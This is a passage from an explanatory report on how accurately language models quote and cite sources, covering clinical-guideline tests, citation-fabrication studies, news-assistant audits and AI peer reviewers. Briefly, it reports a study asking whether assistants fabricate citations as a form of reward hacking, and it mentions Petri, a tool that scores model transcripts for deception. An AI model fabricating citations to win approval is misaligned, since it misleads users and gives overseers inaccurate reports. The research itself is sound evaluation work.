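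Raters judged GopherCite's answers plausible and supported by the quotation 80% of the time on a set of factual questions, and 67% of the time on questions that called for longer explanations. These figures rose to 90% and 80% when GopherCite could decline to answer the third of questions it was least certain about. A supported answer could still be false. For example, when asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and cited the drink's advertising slogan.

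McAleese and Trębacz worked on GopherCite and later on CriticGPT, so they knew how to force exact quotations, but the published description of CriticGPT mentions only a forced opening marker. Copying is easier for a critic than it was for GopherCite, because a critic quotes from a single answer instead of a collection of web pages. However, a critic's comments are judgements, and a quotation seldom settles whether they are right.

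Quote-tuning, which Jingyu Zhang and colleagues at Johns Hopkins University described in 2024, trains a model to quote from memory. The model writes several answers to a question, and a program measures how much of each appears word for word in a trusted collection such as Wikipedia. Further training teaches the model to prefer answers with more overlap. This increased verbatim quotation by up to 130% compared with the untuned model, but it does not guarantee that any particular answer is exact.

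The same method would be simpler for critiques, since the program would only have to search the source text. But a reward for overlap alone would favour long quotations and safe, obvious lines. A developer would have to combine it with a reward for finding real problems, and compare critiques that report the same problem, so that they differ mainly in how accurately they quote.

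## How often models misquote: a clinical study and wider citation research

Most developers who want quotations from a model ask for them in the prompt. In *Verifiable by Construction*, computer scientists and nursing researchers at Johns Hopkins University measured how well this works for fourteen models. Most of the models copied accurately nearly every time, but their quotations often supported only part of the claim they accompanied.

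The source text was four clinical guidelines, on preventing heart disease, high blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes. Each model received a question with the relevant sections of the guidelines and had to answer in two or three sentences, using only those sections. After each claim, it had to name a section and copy a short passage from it word for word. As in a critique, the model had the text and chose what to quote.

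GPT-4o-mini wrote the 222 questions, three for each of 74 subsections: one asked for a fact, one described a patient, and one asked how to discuss the subject with a patient. For example, one question gave the blood pressure of a 62-year-old man with diabetes and asked how to classify it. DeepSeek-V4-Flash selected the relevant sections once for each question, so all fourteen models worked from the same text. The selection included the source subsection for about 92% of the questions. The researchers call this a nearly best-case setting because they knew that the guidelines contained the answers.

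### Three checks on each claim

A program split each answer into sentences, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash picked out those that made a checkable clinical claim. Each claim then went through three checks:

1. **Covered:** the claim has a quotation attached to it.
2. **Verbatim:** at least one of its quotations appears in the section that the model named.
3. **Supported:** the verbatim quotations are enough to establish the claim, in the opinion of an AI judge.

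The verbatim check tests whether the quoted words exist. The support check partly tests whether they are the right words, and also tests whether they are sufficient. No check tests whether the claim is true.

The result of the coverage check depends partly on where a model puts its quotations. A quotation counts only for the nearest claim before it, and GPT-4.1 mini tended to put all its quotations at the end of the answer, so only 49.6% of its claims counted as having one. When the researchers let a quotation count for up to five preceding claims, the figure rose to 86.3%.

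### What counted as verbatim

The verbatim check accepts exact, normalised and elided matches. A normalised match ignores capitalisation, extra spaces, and differences between types of dash or between curly and straight quotation marks. It also ignores the guideline's reference numbers, bullets and table formatting, which a model could reasonably leave out. Other punctuation and symbols must match, so a quotation with ">" in place of "≥" would fail.

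An elided match, the most permissive of the three rules, accepts a quotation containing three dots if its pieces appear in the section in the same order. The check ignores pieces shorter than ten characters and requires at least two longer ones. A model could therefore insert an invented "is not" between two sets of dots, and the check would skip it. But the rule made little difference to the results. Half the models had no quotations that needed it, and the highest share was 7.3%, for GPT-4.1 mini.

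The results for three of the models show how much they differed:

| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quotations written | 1,065 | 960 | 783 |
| Exact | 99.5% | 94.3% | 44.8% |
| Normalised | 0.5% | 3.1% | 23.9% |
| Elided | 0% | 0% | 0.3% |
| Failed | 0% | 2.6% | 31.0% |

None of Opus 5's quotations failed. Gemini 3.8 Flash did even better, as all 682 of its quotations matched exactly. Eleven of the fourteen models had failure rates between 0% and 5.5%. The other three were Haiku 4.5, GPT-4.1 mini (33.8%) and GLM-4.7-Flash (21.2%), all lightweight models that cost less to run.

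Haiku 4.5's results also depend heavily on the matching rule. Exact matching would have rejected more than half of its quotations, but nearly half of the rejected ones differed from the guideline only in ways that normalisation ignores.

A quotation can fail without being invented. The program searches only the section the model names, so a real sentence fails if the model names the wrong one. The published rates also combine altered and fabricated quotations, so they can't show which was more common.

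These failure rates are much lower than some earlier figures. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 56% in the contract test in *When Copying Is Hard*, but in this study 93.0% of its quotations were exact and 99.2% passed. The contract test required a particular clause, while this study let the model quote any short passage that seemed relevant, and its quotations averaged about 180 characters. A critic can also choose what to quote, so this study is probably the better guide to how often critics misquote.

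Even a low failure rate adds up over a whole critique. If a critic misquoted as often as GPT-5.4 did, and its errors were independent, about 10% of critiques with four quotations would contain at least one that failed the check, compared with 77% at Haiku 4.5's rate.

### From quotations to supported claims

The next table follows the claims of the same three models through the checks. Each percentage is a share of all the model's claims.

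| | Claude Opus 5 | GPT-5.4 | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claims | 658 | 536 | 345 |
| Has a quotation | 98.0% | 99.8% | 74.8% |
| Has a verbatim quotation | 98.0% | 98.3% | 56.5% |
| At least partly supported | 97.7% | 98.3% | 47.0% |
| Fully supported | 37.1% | 75.6% | 24.9% |

The share of fully supported claims is the product of three rates: how many claims have a quotation, how many of those have a verbatim one, and how many of those have full support. For the three models, this gives

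Opus 5: 0.980 × 1.000 × 0.378 = 0.371

GPT-5.4: 0.998 × 0.985 × 0.769 = 0.756

Haiku 4.5: 0.748 × 0.756 × 0.441 = 0.249

Haiku 4.5 had claims fail at every stage. It sometimes ended an answer with a summary that quoted nothing, and nearly a quarter of its claims with quotations had none that passed the verbatim check. But when it did have a verbatim quotation, the quotation fully supported the claim slightly more often than Opus 5's did (44.1% against 37.8%), so copying accurately and quoting enough appear to be different skills.

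Haiku 4.5's total is also less certain. The model often wrote the quoted evidence into its answer, and many of its sentences no longer made a complete claim once the program removed the quotations. The study therefore counted only 345 claims in Haiku 4.5's 792 sentences, compared with 658 in Opus 5's 674.

### What the judge meant by support

The judge, again DeepSeek-V4-Flash, saw the question, one claim and its verbatim quotations, and had to ignore anything else it knew. It could use the question to understand the claim. If the question described a pregnant patient, for example, the judge wouldn't mark down a claim about "she" because the quotation didn't mention her. It then chose one of four verdicts:

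- **Fully supported:** the quotations establish every point in the claim.
- **Partially supported:** they establish some points but not all.
- **Not supported:** they establish none, for instance because they are about something else.
- **Contradicted:** they conflict with at least one point.

In one partially supported claim, Opus 5 wrote that a patient should be told about taking 81 mg of aspirin daily from the twelfth week of pregnancy to reduce her risk of pre-eclampsia. The quotation covered the advice, the dose and the purpose but not the twelfth week, so a clinician relying on the quotation would still have to look up when to start. In another, GLM-5.2 gave the doses of two statins and the reduction in cholesterol they can achieve, but the sentence it quoted named the drugs without those numbers.

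Across the fourteen models, 7,049 claims had at least one verbatim quotation. The judge found that 3,902 of them were fully supported, 3,027 were partially supported, 118 were not supported, and two conflicted with their quotations. Few claims fell into "not supported", the category closest to a misattached comment, so the models seldom quoted a passage unrelated to the claim. The three lightweight models accounted for 86 of the 118 unsupported claims.

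About 87% of the claims that fell short added something that wasn't in the quotation, like the twelfth week. The others overstated something that was in it. Some turned a treatment that the guideline called "reasonable" into one that doctors "should" use, or extended advice about one group of patients to all patients. A few turned a correlation into a cause.

Long claims are harder to support because they make more points. About half of Opus 5's claims had 35 words or more, compared with 29% of GPT-5.4's. But length explains only a small part of the difference in full support between the two models. Among claims of fewer than 25 words, quotations fully supported 59.3% of Opus 5's and 81.0% of GPT-5.4's. If Opus 5 had written the same mix of short and long claims as GPT-5.4, its rate of full support would have been about 45% instead of 38%, still far below GPT-5.4's 77%.

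Partial support is a less serious fault in a critique. In the earlier bank-account program, comment B quoted the line that raises an error and objected that `withdraw_all` doesn't catch it. The line shows that the error exists, but to show that it isn't caught, the critic would have had to quote the whole of `withdraw_all`, because the objection is that something is missing from it. The comment is true and its quotation is useful, yet this judge would probably call it partially supported. A tool that deleted every comment without full support would delete many good ones. It would make more sense to show the reader which part of the comment the quotation doesn't support.

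### Finding the missing evidence

A claim can lack support because the model made part of it up, or because the model read the evidence and didn't quote it. To find out which was more common, the researchers took the partially supported claims that added something to the quoted text. They gave DeepSeek-V4-Flash each claim and all the sections the model had read when writing it, and asked for passages, copied word for word, that would support the whole claim. A program then checked that the passages were in the guidelines.

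For Opus 5, this search found passages for 316 of 345 claims. Adding these claims to those that already had full support raised its total from 37.1% to 85.1%. GPT-5.4's total rose from 75.6% to 92.7%. Haiku 4.5's rose only from 24.9% to 38.6%, because the test excluded claims that had failed an earlier check.

The result suggests that Opus 5 usually took its additional details from the guidelines but quoted too little. The 85.1% is less certain than the other figures, though. The program confirmed that the new passages were real, but only the model that found them judged whether they were sufficient, and it may have been too willing to accept them.

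The prompt asked for "a SHORT verbatim passage", so models that left out supporting details were partly following instructions. The researchers reran all the models with a prompt that asked for a passage supporting every point of the claim. Among claims with a verbatim quotation, the rate of full support rose for every model, by 11.3 percentage points on average. As a share of all claims, full support rose to 54.0% for Opus 5, 88.2% for GPT-5.4 and 30.9% for Haiku 4.5. The quotations were about 27% longer.

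Some of these gains may be due to chance. When the researchers repeated the original test twice, Opus 5 scored 43.4% and 43.2%, so the usual figure of 37.1% is the lowest of its three results. Compared with the average of the three, the new prompt raised its score by about 13 points instead of 17.

Longer quotations also give a model more chances to make a mistake. The share of GPT-5 mini's claims with a verbatim quotation fell from 99.1% to 94.7% under the second prompt, though most models changed little. GPT-4.1 mini got worse overall because it attached quotations to fewer claims. The second prompt's wording still seems the better starting point for a critic, with a program to check the quotations.

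### How far to trust the judge

Unlike the verbatim check, the support figures depend on a model acting as judge. Two of the researchers checked its verdicts by labelling 70 claim-quotation pairs without seeing them. One agreed with the judge in 91.4% of cases and the other in 88.6%, about as often as they agreed with each other (91.4%).

In every disagreement, the judge gave the claim less credit than the person did. Of 30 claims the judge had called partially supported, one researcher thought four had full support and the other thought five did. The judge was instructed to choose the less generous verdict in borderline cases, which helps explain the pattern. If the same proportion of Opus 5's partially supported claims deserved full support, its total would be about 45% to 47% instead of 37.1%. This rough estimate comes from a small sample covering several models, but it suggests that the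 published rates of full support are somewhat too low.

Two other judges gave different totals, but both also found full support more often for GPT-5.4's claims than for Opus 5's. Among claims with a verbatim quotation, GPT-5 mini found full support for 38.9% of Opus 5's and 76.3% of GPT-5.4's, almost the same as the main judge. Grok 4.3 was stricter, with 29.6% and 64.1%. The gap between Opus 5 and GPT-5.4 is therefore more reliable than the exact score of either.

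DeepSeek-V4-Flash was one of the fourteen models tested, but it also chose the sections, identified the claims, judged them and searched for missing evidence. The researchers saw no sign that it favoured its own answers as a judge, but they couldn't rule out an effect from its other roles.

A fully supported claim can also be wrong, as the researchers point out, because a guideline may be out of date.

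### References cited from memory

Fabrication rates are much higher in studies that give the model no source text. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, Topaz, Zhang and colleagues (2026) removed one reference from each of 69 passages from biomedical papers. They asked the models, which couldn't search the web, to supply the missing reference with its title, authors, journal, year and an identifier that leads to the paper.

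The researchers looked up each title in four databases and checked near matches by hand. They counted a reference as fabricated if its title matched no paper. This happened in 55.4% of 24,518 responses. Rates for individual models ranged from 10.2% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 98.4% for Ministral 3B, a small model.

The lowest fabrication rate depends on whether declined requests are counted. Opus 4.8 declined 52.1% of the requests on the grounds that it couldn't give reliable details. Of the references it did supply, 21.3% were fabricated. Declining is the right response when a model can't give a reliable answer, but the 21.3% rate is the one that matters to a reader who gets a reference from Opus 4.8. The test was also unusually hard, because in 50 of the 69 passages the removed reference was itself a fake that had appeared in print.

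Some references named real papers but got the details wrong, much as a misquotation alters a real passage. Claude Opus 4.6 identified a real paper with a working identifier in 77.6% of responses, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so in 76.6%. But Opus 4.6 got all the details right in 54.6% of responses, and Sonnet 4.5 in only 19.9%. Across the models, the usual error was a correct first author followed by invented co-authors.

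Zhao, Tang and Qian (2026), in *Do Deployment Constraints Make LLMs Hallucinate Citations?*, asked four models to write short academic texts with references, also from memory. A program compared each of the 17,443 references with records in two databases and gave the closest one a score,

s = 0.60t + 0.20a + 0.15y + 0.05v,

where t is the similarity of the titles, a the overlap between the authors' names, y the agreement of the years and v the similarity of the journal or conference names. Each runs from 0 to 1. The program accepted a reference as existing if s was at least 0.85, called it fabricated if s was below 0.60 or it found no candidate, and left the rest unresolved.

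No model had more than 47.5% of its references accepted under any of five prompts. The rest weren't necessarily fake, because between 36% and 61% of references were unresolved, depending on the model and the prompt. When the researchers checked 35 of these by hand, they judged 16 fabricated and four real, and couldn't settle the other 15.

Zhao and colleagues also used a different scoring rule from Topaz and colleagues, so the two studies can't be compared directly, even though both looked at references from memory. If a reference had the right title, year, journal and identifier but entirely wrong authors, Zhao and colleagues would score it 0.60 + 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.80 and leave it unresolved, while Topaz and colleagues would count it as a real paper.

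How often models invent references also depends on the request. When Zhao and colleagues asked for papers from a recent period, typically five years long, the share of references they could confirm fell from 38.1% to 11.9% for Claude Sonnet and from 23.5% to 1.9% for GPT-4o. The models nearly always gave dates within the period, but made up papers to do so.

*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* tested the effect of asking for citations on twelve versions of open models, some with only basic training on text and others with the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Asking for citations changed the fabrication rate by 47.8 percentage points more in the assistants than in the other models. The results don't show whether the assistants had learned that citations earn approval or were just following instructions. Either way, they are another reason to let a critic report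 that it has nothing to quote.

### Why these are not misquotation rates

A model citing from memory has to know which papers exist, whereas a critic has its source text in the input.

The studies also measure different things. Topaz and colleagues checked whether a paper existed and whether its details were right. They didn't ask for quotations or check whether the paper supported the passage citing it. An accurate reference can come with an invented quotation, or the other way round.

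Comparing rates of fabricated references with rates of misquotation would be misleading, as the Claude results show. Opus 4.8 fabricated 21.3% of the references it supplied from memory, while Opus 5 misquoted none of the 1,065 passages it had in front of it. Some of the difference may come from improvements to the model, but the tasks differ far more than the versions do. We can likewise infer almost nothing from Ministral 3B's 98.4% rate about how often it would misquote a program it was reviewing.

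The figures for citing from memory do apply when a critic cites outside work from memory, for instance to object that "earlier work has shown the opposite".

Giving the model a search engine makes fabrication less common, but doesn't end it. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the web links in answers from ten models and research agents, most of which could search. They called a link hallucinated if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. The rate was between 3% and 13%. A working link can still lead to a page without the quoted words, and Rao and colleagues write that such quotations need a separate study.

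The researchers also gave three models a tool for checking links and let them revise their answers, which reduced the share of links that didn't work to under 1%. In a preliminary test, a smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the same tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already rejected, through as many as fourteen rounds of correction. Giving a critic a second chance to quote therefore helps only if the critic acts on the result of the check.

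### Quotations in AI news answers

Tests of AI assistants on news questions count quotations, but in different ways. For *Representation of BBC News content in AI Assistants* (2025), the BBC put 100 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in December 2024, asking them to use BBC articles where possible. BBC journalists then checked the answers.

The BBC reported that 13% of quotations from its articles were altered or weren't in the article cited. This figure is the number of faulty quotations, eight, divided by the 62 responses that contained BBC quotations, rather than by the total number of quotations. Each of those responses had at least one quotation, so the true share was at most 13%. If they averaged two quotations each, it was 8 out of 124, or 6.5%.

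In one answer, Perplexity misquoted a statement that the family of the singer Liam Payne made after his death. It changed "kind, funny and brave soul" to "kind, loving, and brave soul" and made some smaller changes. The difference is slight, but readers expect a family's statement to be quoted exactly. In another answer, Perplexity quoted a police source whose words weren't in the article it cited but were in a different BBC article. That quotation was real, but a checker that searched only the cited page would have called it fabricated.

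The BBC then repeated the research with the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 broadcasters in 18 countries assessed 2,709 responses from the free versions of the same four assistants, generated in May and June 2025. Of the 1,053 responses with direct quotations, 12% had significant problems with those quotations. Gemini had the highest rate, at 20%, and Copilot the lowest, at 4%.

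Unlike the BBC's 13%, this 12% is a share of responses and includes other kinds of error. The journalists checked who had spoken as well as the words. ChatGPT, for example, correctly quoted a Ukrainian minister calling a minerals deal "balanced and fair", but attributed the words to President Zelensky. A string search would have passed that quotation. But the 12% leaves out problems that the journalists considered minor, some of which a string search would have caught.

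Perplexity made several of these errors in one answer about a strike by refuse collectors in Birmingham. Under the heading "Key Quotes", it attributed a statement to the city council that the journalists couldn't find anywhere. It also presented a paraphrase of a union leader's words as a direct quotation. It quoted her as saying that her members could not "withstand drastic pay reductions", but in the BBC article she said that they "can't afford to have savage pay cuts".

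These assistants could search the web, so their task resembles a critique more than citing from memory does. But the journalists saw only the finished answers, so they couldn't tell whether an assistant had the full article in its input or only an extract from the search results. The assistants are also old now. ChatGPT was running GPT-4o, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was behind Gemini. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the October 2025 report's figures in its coverage of an EBU event in July 2026.

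### Comparing the rates

The verbatim check on the clinical answers gives the most relevant misquotation rates for a critic that has the whole text in its input. Misquotation may be more common in code, where repeated lines make copying harder, or in critiques that quote long passages. The table lists what each study counted.

| Study | What it counted | Denominator | Resemblance to writing a critique |
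|---|---|---|---|
| *Verifiable by Construction* | Quotations that failed the verbatim check: 0% to 33.8% | All quotations by each model | Close: the model has the text and chooses what to quote |
| *Verifiable by Construction* | Claims with full support from verbatim quotations: 13.2% to 78.3% | All claims by each model | Partial: the claims restate a text, while comments judge one |
| BBC | Quotations altered or not in the cited article: 8, reported as 13% | 62 responses with BBC quotations | Partial: the assistant has to find the article first |
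| EBU | Responses with significant quotation problems: 12% | 1,053 responses with direct quotations | Partial: as for the BBC, but wrong speakers also count |
| Rao and colleagues | Links that probably never existed: 3% to 13% | All links tested for each model | Slight: a link contains no quoted words |
| Topaz and colleagues | References to papers that no database lists: 10.2% to 98.4% | All responses by each model, including refusals | Very slight: the model works from memory |
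| Zhao and colleagues | References confirmed to exist: 47.5% at most | All references by each model under each prompt | Very slight: the model works from memory |

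## AI reviewers and audit judges that quote their evidence

A reviewer has to find fault with a text rather than restate it, as the clinical answers in the last section did. In the largest expert study of AI reviewers' individual criticisms, Kim and colleagues had 45 scientists spend 469 hours rating 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro.

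Each model could make up to five criticisms of a paper. It was prompted to quote exact sentences or blocks of code as evidence and to follow each quotation with a comment of five to seven sentences. Human reviewers chose their own format.

### Good evidence and wrong criticisms

The experts answered up to three questions about each criticism. They first judged whether its main point was correct and clearly stated, with instructions to answer "not correct" if they had even slight doubt. If the criticism passed, they judged how significant it was. If it was at least marginally significant, they judged whether its evidence was sufficient. The table gives the averages per paper.

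| Reviewer | Correct | Sufficient evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Top-rated human | 92.3% | 92.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 97.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 96.5% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 89.5% |
| Lowest-rated human | 79.1% | 89.7% |

The top-rated human is a demanding comparison because the expert rated all the human reviewers' criticisms of each paper and then picked the best reviewer.

The evidence column covers only criticisms that experts had already rated correct and at least marginally significant, so the 97% for GPT-5.2 is not a share of everything it wrote. Its criticisms received 442 ratings, counting a criticism twice if two experts rated it. Experts rated the criticism correct in 384 of these, at least marginally significant in 354, and sufficiently supported by evidence in 345, or 78% of the total. The same calculation gives 76% for Claude Opus 4.5, 71% for Gemini 3.0 Pro and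 73% for the top-rated humans.

Across the three models, experts answered "not correct" in 211 of 1,377 ratings, about 15%. The required format included quotations for these criticisms too. But the form ended when an expert answered "not correct", so experts didn't score the evidence for criticisms they judged wrong, and the study doesn't show how many of those criticisms had accurate quotations.

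In one case, GPT-5.2 based a comment on the number 281, which appears in the paper's main text. A supplementary figure gives the number as 69281, and the expert concluded that 281 was a typo. A string search would have found 281 in the main text, and a rater who looked only at that passage would also have accepted it.

A criticism can also be accurate but irrelevant. GPT-5.2 criticized a particle physics paper for not publishing enough detail for outsiders to reproduce its analysis, and quoted the sentence describing the data fit. The expert agreed that the details were missing but considered this irrelevant, because physicists at CERN keep such material internally and nobody expects them to publish it. The most common complaint about the AI reviewers was that they failed to account for what a field treats as normal, which made up 54 of the 260 remarks on weaknesses.

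Quotations are most useful when the criticism is that two passages conflict. Gemini 3.0 Pro reviewed a paper about a wireless health-monitoring patch and quoted its claim that the sensor samples at up to 800 Hz (800 readings a second). It then quoted the authors' code, which waits half a second in each cycle and so takes only about two readings a second. The expert found a note in the code saying that the delay was needed "in order not to clog the port". If the authors used that code for their measurements, the published data can't have come from the wireless system they describe. The two quotations nearly prove the criticism by themselves, although Gemini slightly exaggerates the gap by calling it three orders of magnitude when it is a factor of about 400.

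### Five remarks about misquotation

Experts could add remarks to their ratings, and Kim and colleagues sorted the ones about weaknesses into 16 categories. One category, for reviewers that misquote or fabricate a quotation, contains five remarks, only one of which clearly describes a misquotation.

| AI reviewer | Expert's remark | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | The reviewer "incorrectly quoted the author" and then said the author's claims were incorrect | An altered or fabricated quotation |
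| Gemini 3.0 Pro | The reviewer compared sentences from different parts of the manuscript, about different parts of the process | Real passages that don't belong together |
| GPT-5.2 | "I could not find CuTe in both main text and supplementary information" | Possibly an invented term |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | "I could not observe the discrepancies pointed out by the reviewer" | Probably a false criticism |
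| GPT-5.2 | "I doubt AI run the model" | Doubt about whether the reviewer ran the model |

The misquotation in the top row is the most harmful kind, because the reviewer changed the author's words and then criticised the change, as in comment A of the bank-account critique. The expert was surprised that an AI reviewer could make such a simple mistake.

The remark about sentences from different parts of the manuscript is closer to a misattached comment. Both sentences may be quoted exactly, and a search would find them, but they describe different steps and so don't contradict each other. The last two remarks don't mention a quotation.

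Five out of 260 is 1.9%, but that is a share of complaints and doesn't measure how often the models misquoted. The rating form had no question about quotations and remarks were optional, so an expert who noticed a misquotation could answer "not correct" without explaining why. An expert who judged a criticism from their knowledge of the field had no reason to look up the quoted words. The models made roughly 1,000 criticisms, many with several quotations, and nobody counted how many quotations the experts checked. Two of the five remarks also came from the same expert on the same paper.

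The sorting of the remarks adds more uncertainty. In the main account of the method, the researchers say only that they categorised the remarks manually, and related faults ended up in other categories. For example, one expert wrote that a link in an AI review's fifth citation was wrong, but the remark is in the category for excessive demands because most of it is about such demands.

A program could calculate the missing rate by running a normalised match on every quotation, since the manuscripts and the researchers' data are public. The AI reviewers could also have checked their own quotations, because each had a terminal, and a single terminal command can search a file for a phrase. Their prompt included a step, marked "Very Important", for making sure that every criticism was factually correct, but no step for comparing the quotations with the files.

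A program that checks quotations would need to tolerate some differences from the source. Reviewing a paper on protein interactions, Gemini 3.0 Pro found that the paper's code leaked test data into training, and an expert who read the code confirmed it. The quotation printed with this criticism contains the line `def train(self, ...):`, which is not valid Python, so somebody must have shortened the code. It may have been the AI reviewer, despite the instruction to quote exactly, or the researchers when they prepared the example for print. People do alter quotations. The researchers' paper prints one expert's praise for an AI reviewer twice, with "impressive" in one place and "quite impressive" in the other. Requiring an exact match would have rejected the shortened code, and with it a true and serious criticism.

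### Which text did the reviewer see?

Models that review long papers don't always have the source text in their context when they write. In the study by Kim and colleagues, papers came with about 297 files of code on average, although half had 18 or fewer. When the record of a reviewer's work grew too long, software replaced the older parts with a summary written by the same model. Kim and colleagues blame this for many of the cases in which a reviewer said a paper lacked something it contained.

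The summaries could also cause misquotation, although the study didn't test this. If only a summary remains of a passage the agent read early on, the agent has to reopen the file to copy the exact words. Otherwise it is close to quoting from memory, which is much less reliable. Telling the agent to reopen the file before writing each quotation would add little work.

The reviewers also read a converted copy of each paper instead of the published PDF. Their prompt included a warning that the copy might contain errors from optical character recognition (OCR), which turns images of pages into text. The expert who couldn't find CuTe, presumably copper telluride, may have been looking for a formula that existed only in the converted copy.

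The way a paper is converted for an AI reviewer can make a large difference to how faithfully the reviewer reports it. *AppliedScientist* (Vats, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that revises rejected papers in response to AI reviews, and compares two ways of preparing a paper for the AI reviewer. Converting the source files with a standard tool broke tables and mathematical notation, and the reviewer then misreported numbers. It scored 0.365 for faithfulness to the paper, compared with 0.500 when it read an OCR copy of the PDF.

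A checker should therefore keep the converted text that the model read. If a quotation matches that text but not the PDF, the conversion introduced the error and the model copied correctly. If it matches neither, the model probably changed it. A checker that searches only the PDF would count both cases as the model's errors, and one that searches only the converted text would pass quotations that the paper's readers can't find.

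### The AAAI-26 pilot

The AAAI-26 conference on artificial intelligence used AI reviewers on a much larger scale. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas, Schoepp and colleagues, 2026) reports that each of the 22,977 papers that reached full review in the conference's main track received one AI review. The system wrote all of them in less than a day, for less than a dollar per paper. The reviews were clearly labeled as AI-generated, gave no scores and didn't replace any human reviewer.

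OpenAI's GPT-5 examined each paper in five stages, covering its story, presentation, evaluations, correctness and significance. It then drafted a review, criticised the draft and revised it. A finished review had to contain a synopsis, a summary, strengths, weaknesses and a list of references. Quotations from the paper weren't among the required elements. The organisers withheld the exact prompts so that authors couldn't write papers to exploit them.

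Two models checked the reviews. In the self-critique stage, GPT-5 reread its draft against the paper and looked for unsupported claims, factual problems and incomplete citations. This stage could catch a misquotation only if GPT-5 noticed its own mistake.

After the reviews were complete, a smaller model, o4-mini, screened them without seeing the papers. It flagged reviews with offensive or biased language, missing sections or details that revealed an author's identity, and people then inspected them. This helped the organisers find several papers that broke the anonymity rules. But without the papers, o4-mini could not tell real quotations from invented ones. It also rated each review's overall quality and apparent effort, and a confident review with fabricated quotations could score well on both.

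The organisers did check the references in 100 reviews, running all 1,356 citations through a commercial detection tool. The tool marked eight as uncertain and two as fake. The researchers looked these up and found that all eight uncertain citations were real, as was one of the supposed fakes, a technical manual. The other cited a real paper and correctly named the authors but gave the wrong venue. One error in 1,356 is far below the error rates for models that cite from memory, probably because GPT-5 could search the web and had instructions to cite only published work. The check didn't cover whether the cited papers support the criticism, or whether the review describes the submission accurately.

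Biswas and colleagues did match quoted text against its source in another part of the project. To measure how many errors their system could find, they had a model plant 783 errors in copies of published papers, much as OpenAI's contractors planted bugs for CriticGPT. For each error, the model had to quote the passage it was changing, and the program rejected the edit if the quotation didn't match the original file. The full system found 63.9% of the errors, compared with 42.9% for a single prompt. The program needed an exact match to locate the passage it was editing. A review can be produced even if its quotations are wrong, so developers aren't forced to check them.

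In a survey of authors and committee members, respondents rated the AI reviews 0.67 points higher on a five-point scale than the human ones for identifying technical errors. They also rated the AI reviews 0.22 points more likely to make technical errors. Respondents had chosen to take part, and the questions didn't mention quotations.

### Asking a model to check quoted phrases

Vats and colleagues have a model check reviews with the paper in hand. Their judge lists every specific factual claim in a review, including numbers, section references and quoted phrases, and compares each one with the paper. It gives one of three verdicts:

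- **Verified:** the claim appears in the paper, and the judge quotes the matching text.
- **Unverified:** the paper contradicts the claim, and the judge quotes the contradiction.
- **Unverifiable:** the paper neither confirms nor contradicts it.

A review scores 1 if it has no unverified claims, 0.5 if it has one and 0 if it has two or more. Unverifiable claims carry no penalty. Under the prompt's instructions, the judge should not treat failing to find something as a contradiction, and should choose "unverifiable" when in doubt.

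This rule treats fabricated quotations leniently. If the judge checked the bank-account critique, it would probably call comment D's quotation, `log.write(card_number)`, unverifiable and take off no points, because nothing in the program contradicts it. It would penalise comment A if it noticed that the real line has `>=`. A fuzzy match with a 94% threshold does the opposite, accepting A and rejecting D.

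The leniency makes sense for numbers. The judge reads a converted copy that stops at the reference list, so a result it can't find may be in an appendix or a missing table. But sentences from the main text should survive conversion. If a search allowing for small differences can't find one, the reviewer very likely invented or altered it. It would be better to check quoted phrases with a string search and use the three verdicts for everything else. The same search could check the text the judge quotes to support its verdicts, since the judge can misquote too.

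On 100 papers, the judge's scores correlated strongly with those of four human experts (0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement). But this figure also covers how many of the human reviewers' points the AI review raised and how well the review's verdict fitted its criticisms, so it doesn't show how well the judge checks quotations.

Kim and colleagues had models judge whether criticisms were correct, using 908 criticisms that two experts had rated independently. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with the experts on correctness 87.9% of the time, compared with 85.8% agreement between the experts themselves.

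That looks like human-level checking, but most of the criticisms were correct to begin with. Both experts called 743 of them correct, and they disagreed about roughly 129. A judge that approved every criticism without reading it would have agreed with an expert, on average, in

(743 + 129/2) / 908 = 88.9%

of cases, slightly more often than Claude did. The agreement rate therefore says little about whether a model can find the wrong criticisms, which is what a checker is for. A better test would report how many of the criticisms that both experts rejected the model also rejected. There were only about 36 of those, so even that figure would be imprecise.

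### When several AI reviewers agree

If a rater has no time to check a criticism and asks a second AI reviewer instead, agreement between the two AI reviewers is weaker evidence than it seems. Kim and colleagues paired criticisms of the same paper by different reviewers and estimated how often both made the same point about the same part of the paper. The figure was 20.9% for two AI models and 3.4% for two people.

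*Sem-Detect* (Duarte, Tufts and colleagues, 2026) uses this tendency to identify reviews written by AI. The program splits a review into separate claims and compares each one with the claims in three AI-written reviews of the same paper. It then scores how similar each claim is in meaning to its closest match, with 1 as the maximum. The median score was about 0.73 for AI-written reviews and about 0.64 for human ones, and it stayed near 0.64 when an AI model had polished the human reviewer's wording.

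These scores measure how similar two reviews are. Reviews can be similar because both are right, but models that flag the same things may also share mistakes, especially if they are all given the same faulty conversion of a table. Searching the paper for the quoted words gives a rater information that doesn't depend on the models.

Two reviewers can quote the same passage and criticize different things about it. The three AI reviewers together commented on the same parts of the paper as 83.0% of the human reviewers' criticisms, but made the same criticism in only 46.3% of cases. When an AI review and a human review quote the same sentence, a rater still has to read both comments to find out whether they object to the same thing.

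### Citing a transcript

Some AI judges review a model's behaviour instead of a document. Petri, an open-source tool Anthropic released in 2025, uses one model to hold conversations with the model under test and a judge model to score the transcripts for problems such as deception. The judge first extracts highlights from each transcript, citing the passages they come from, and then scores it. Researchers may have thousands of transcripts, so they rely on the highlights to decide which to read.

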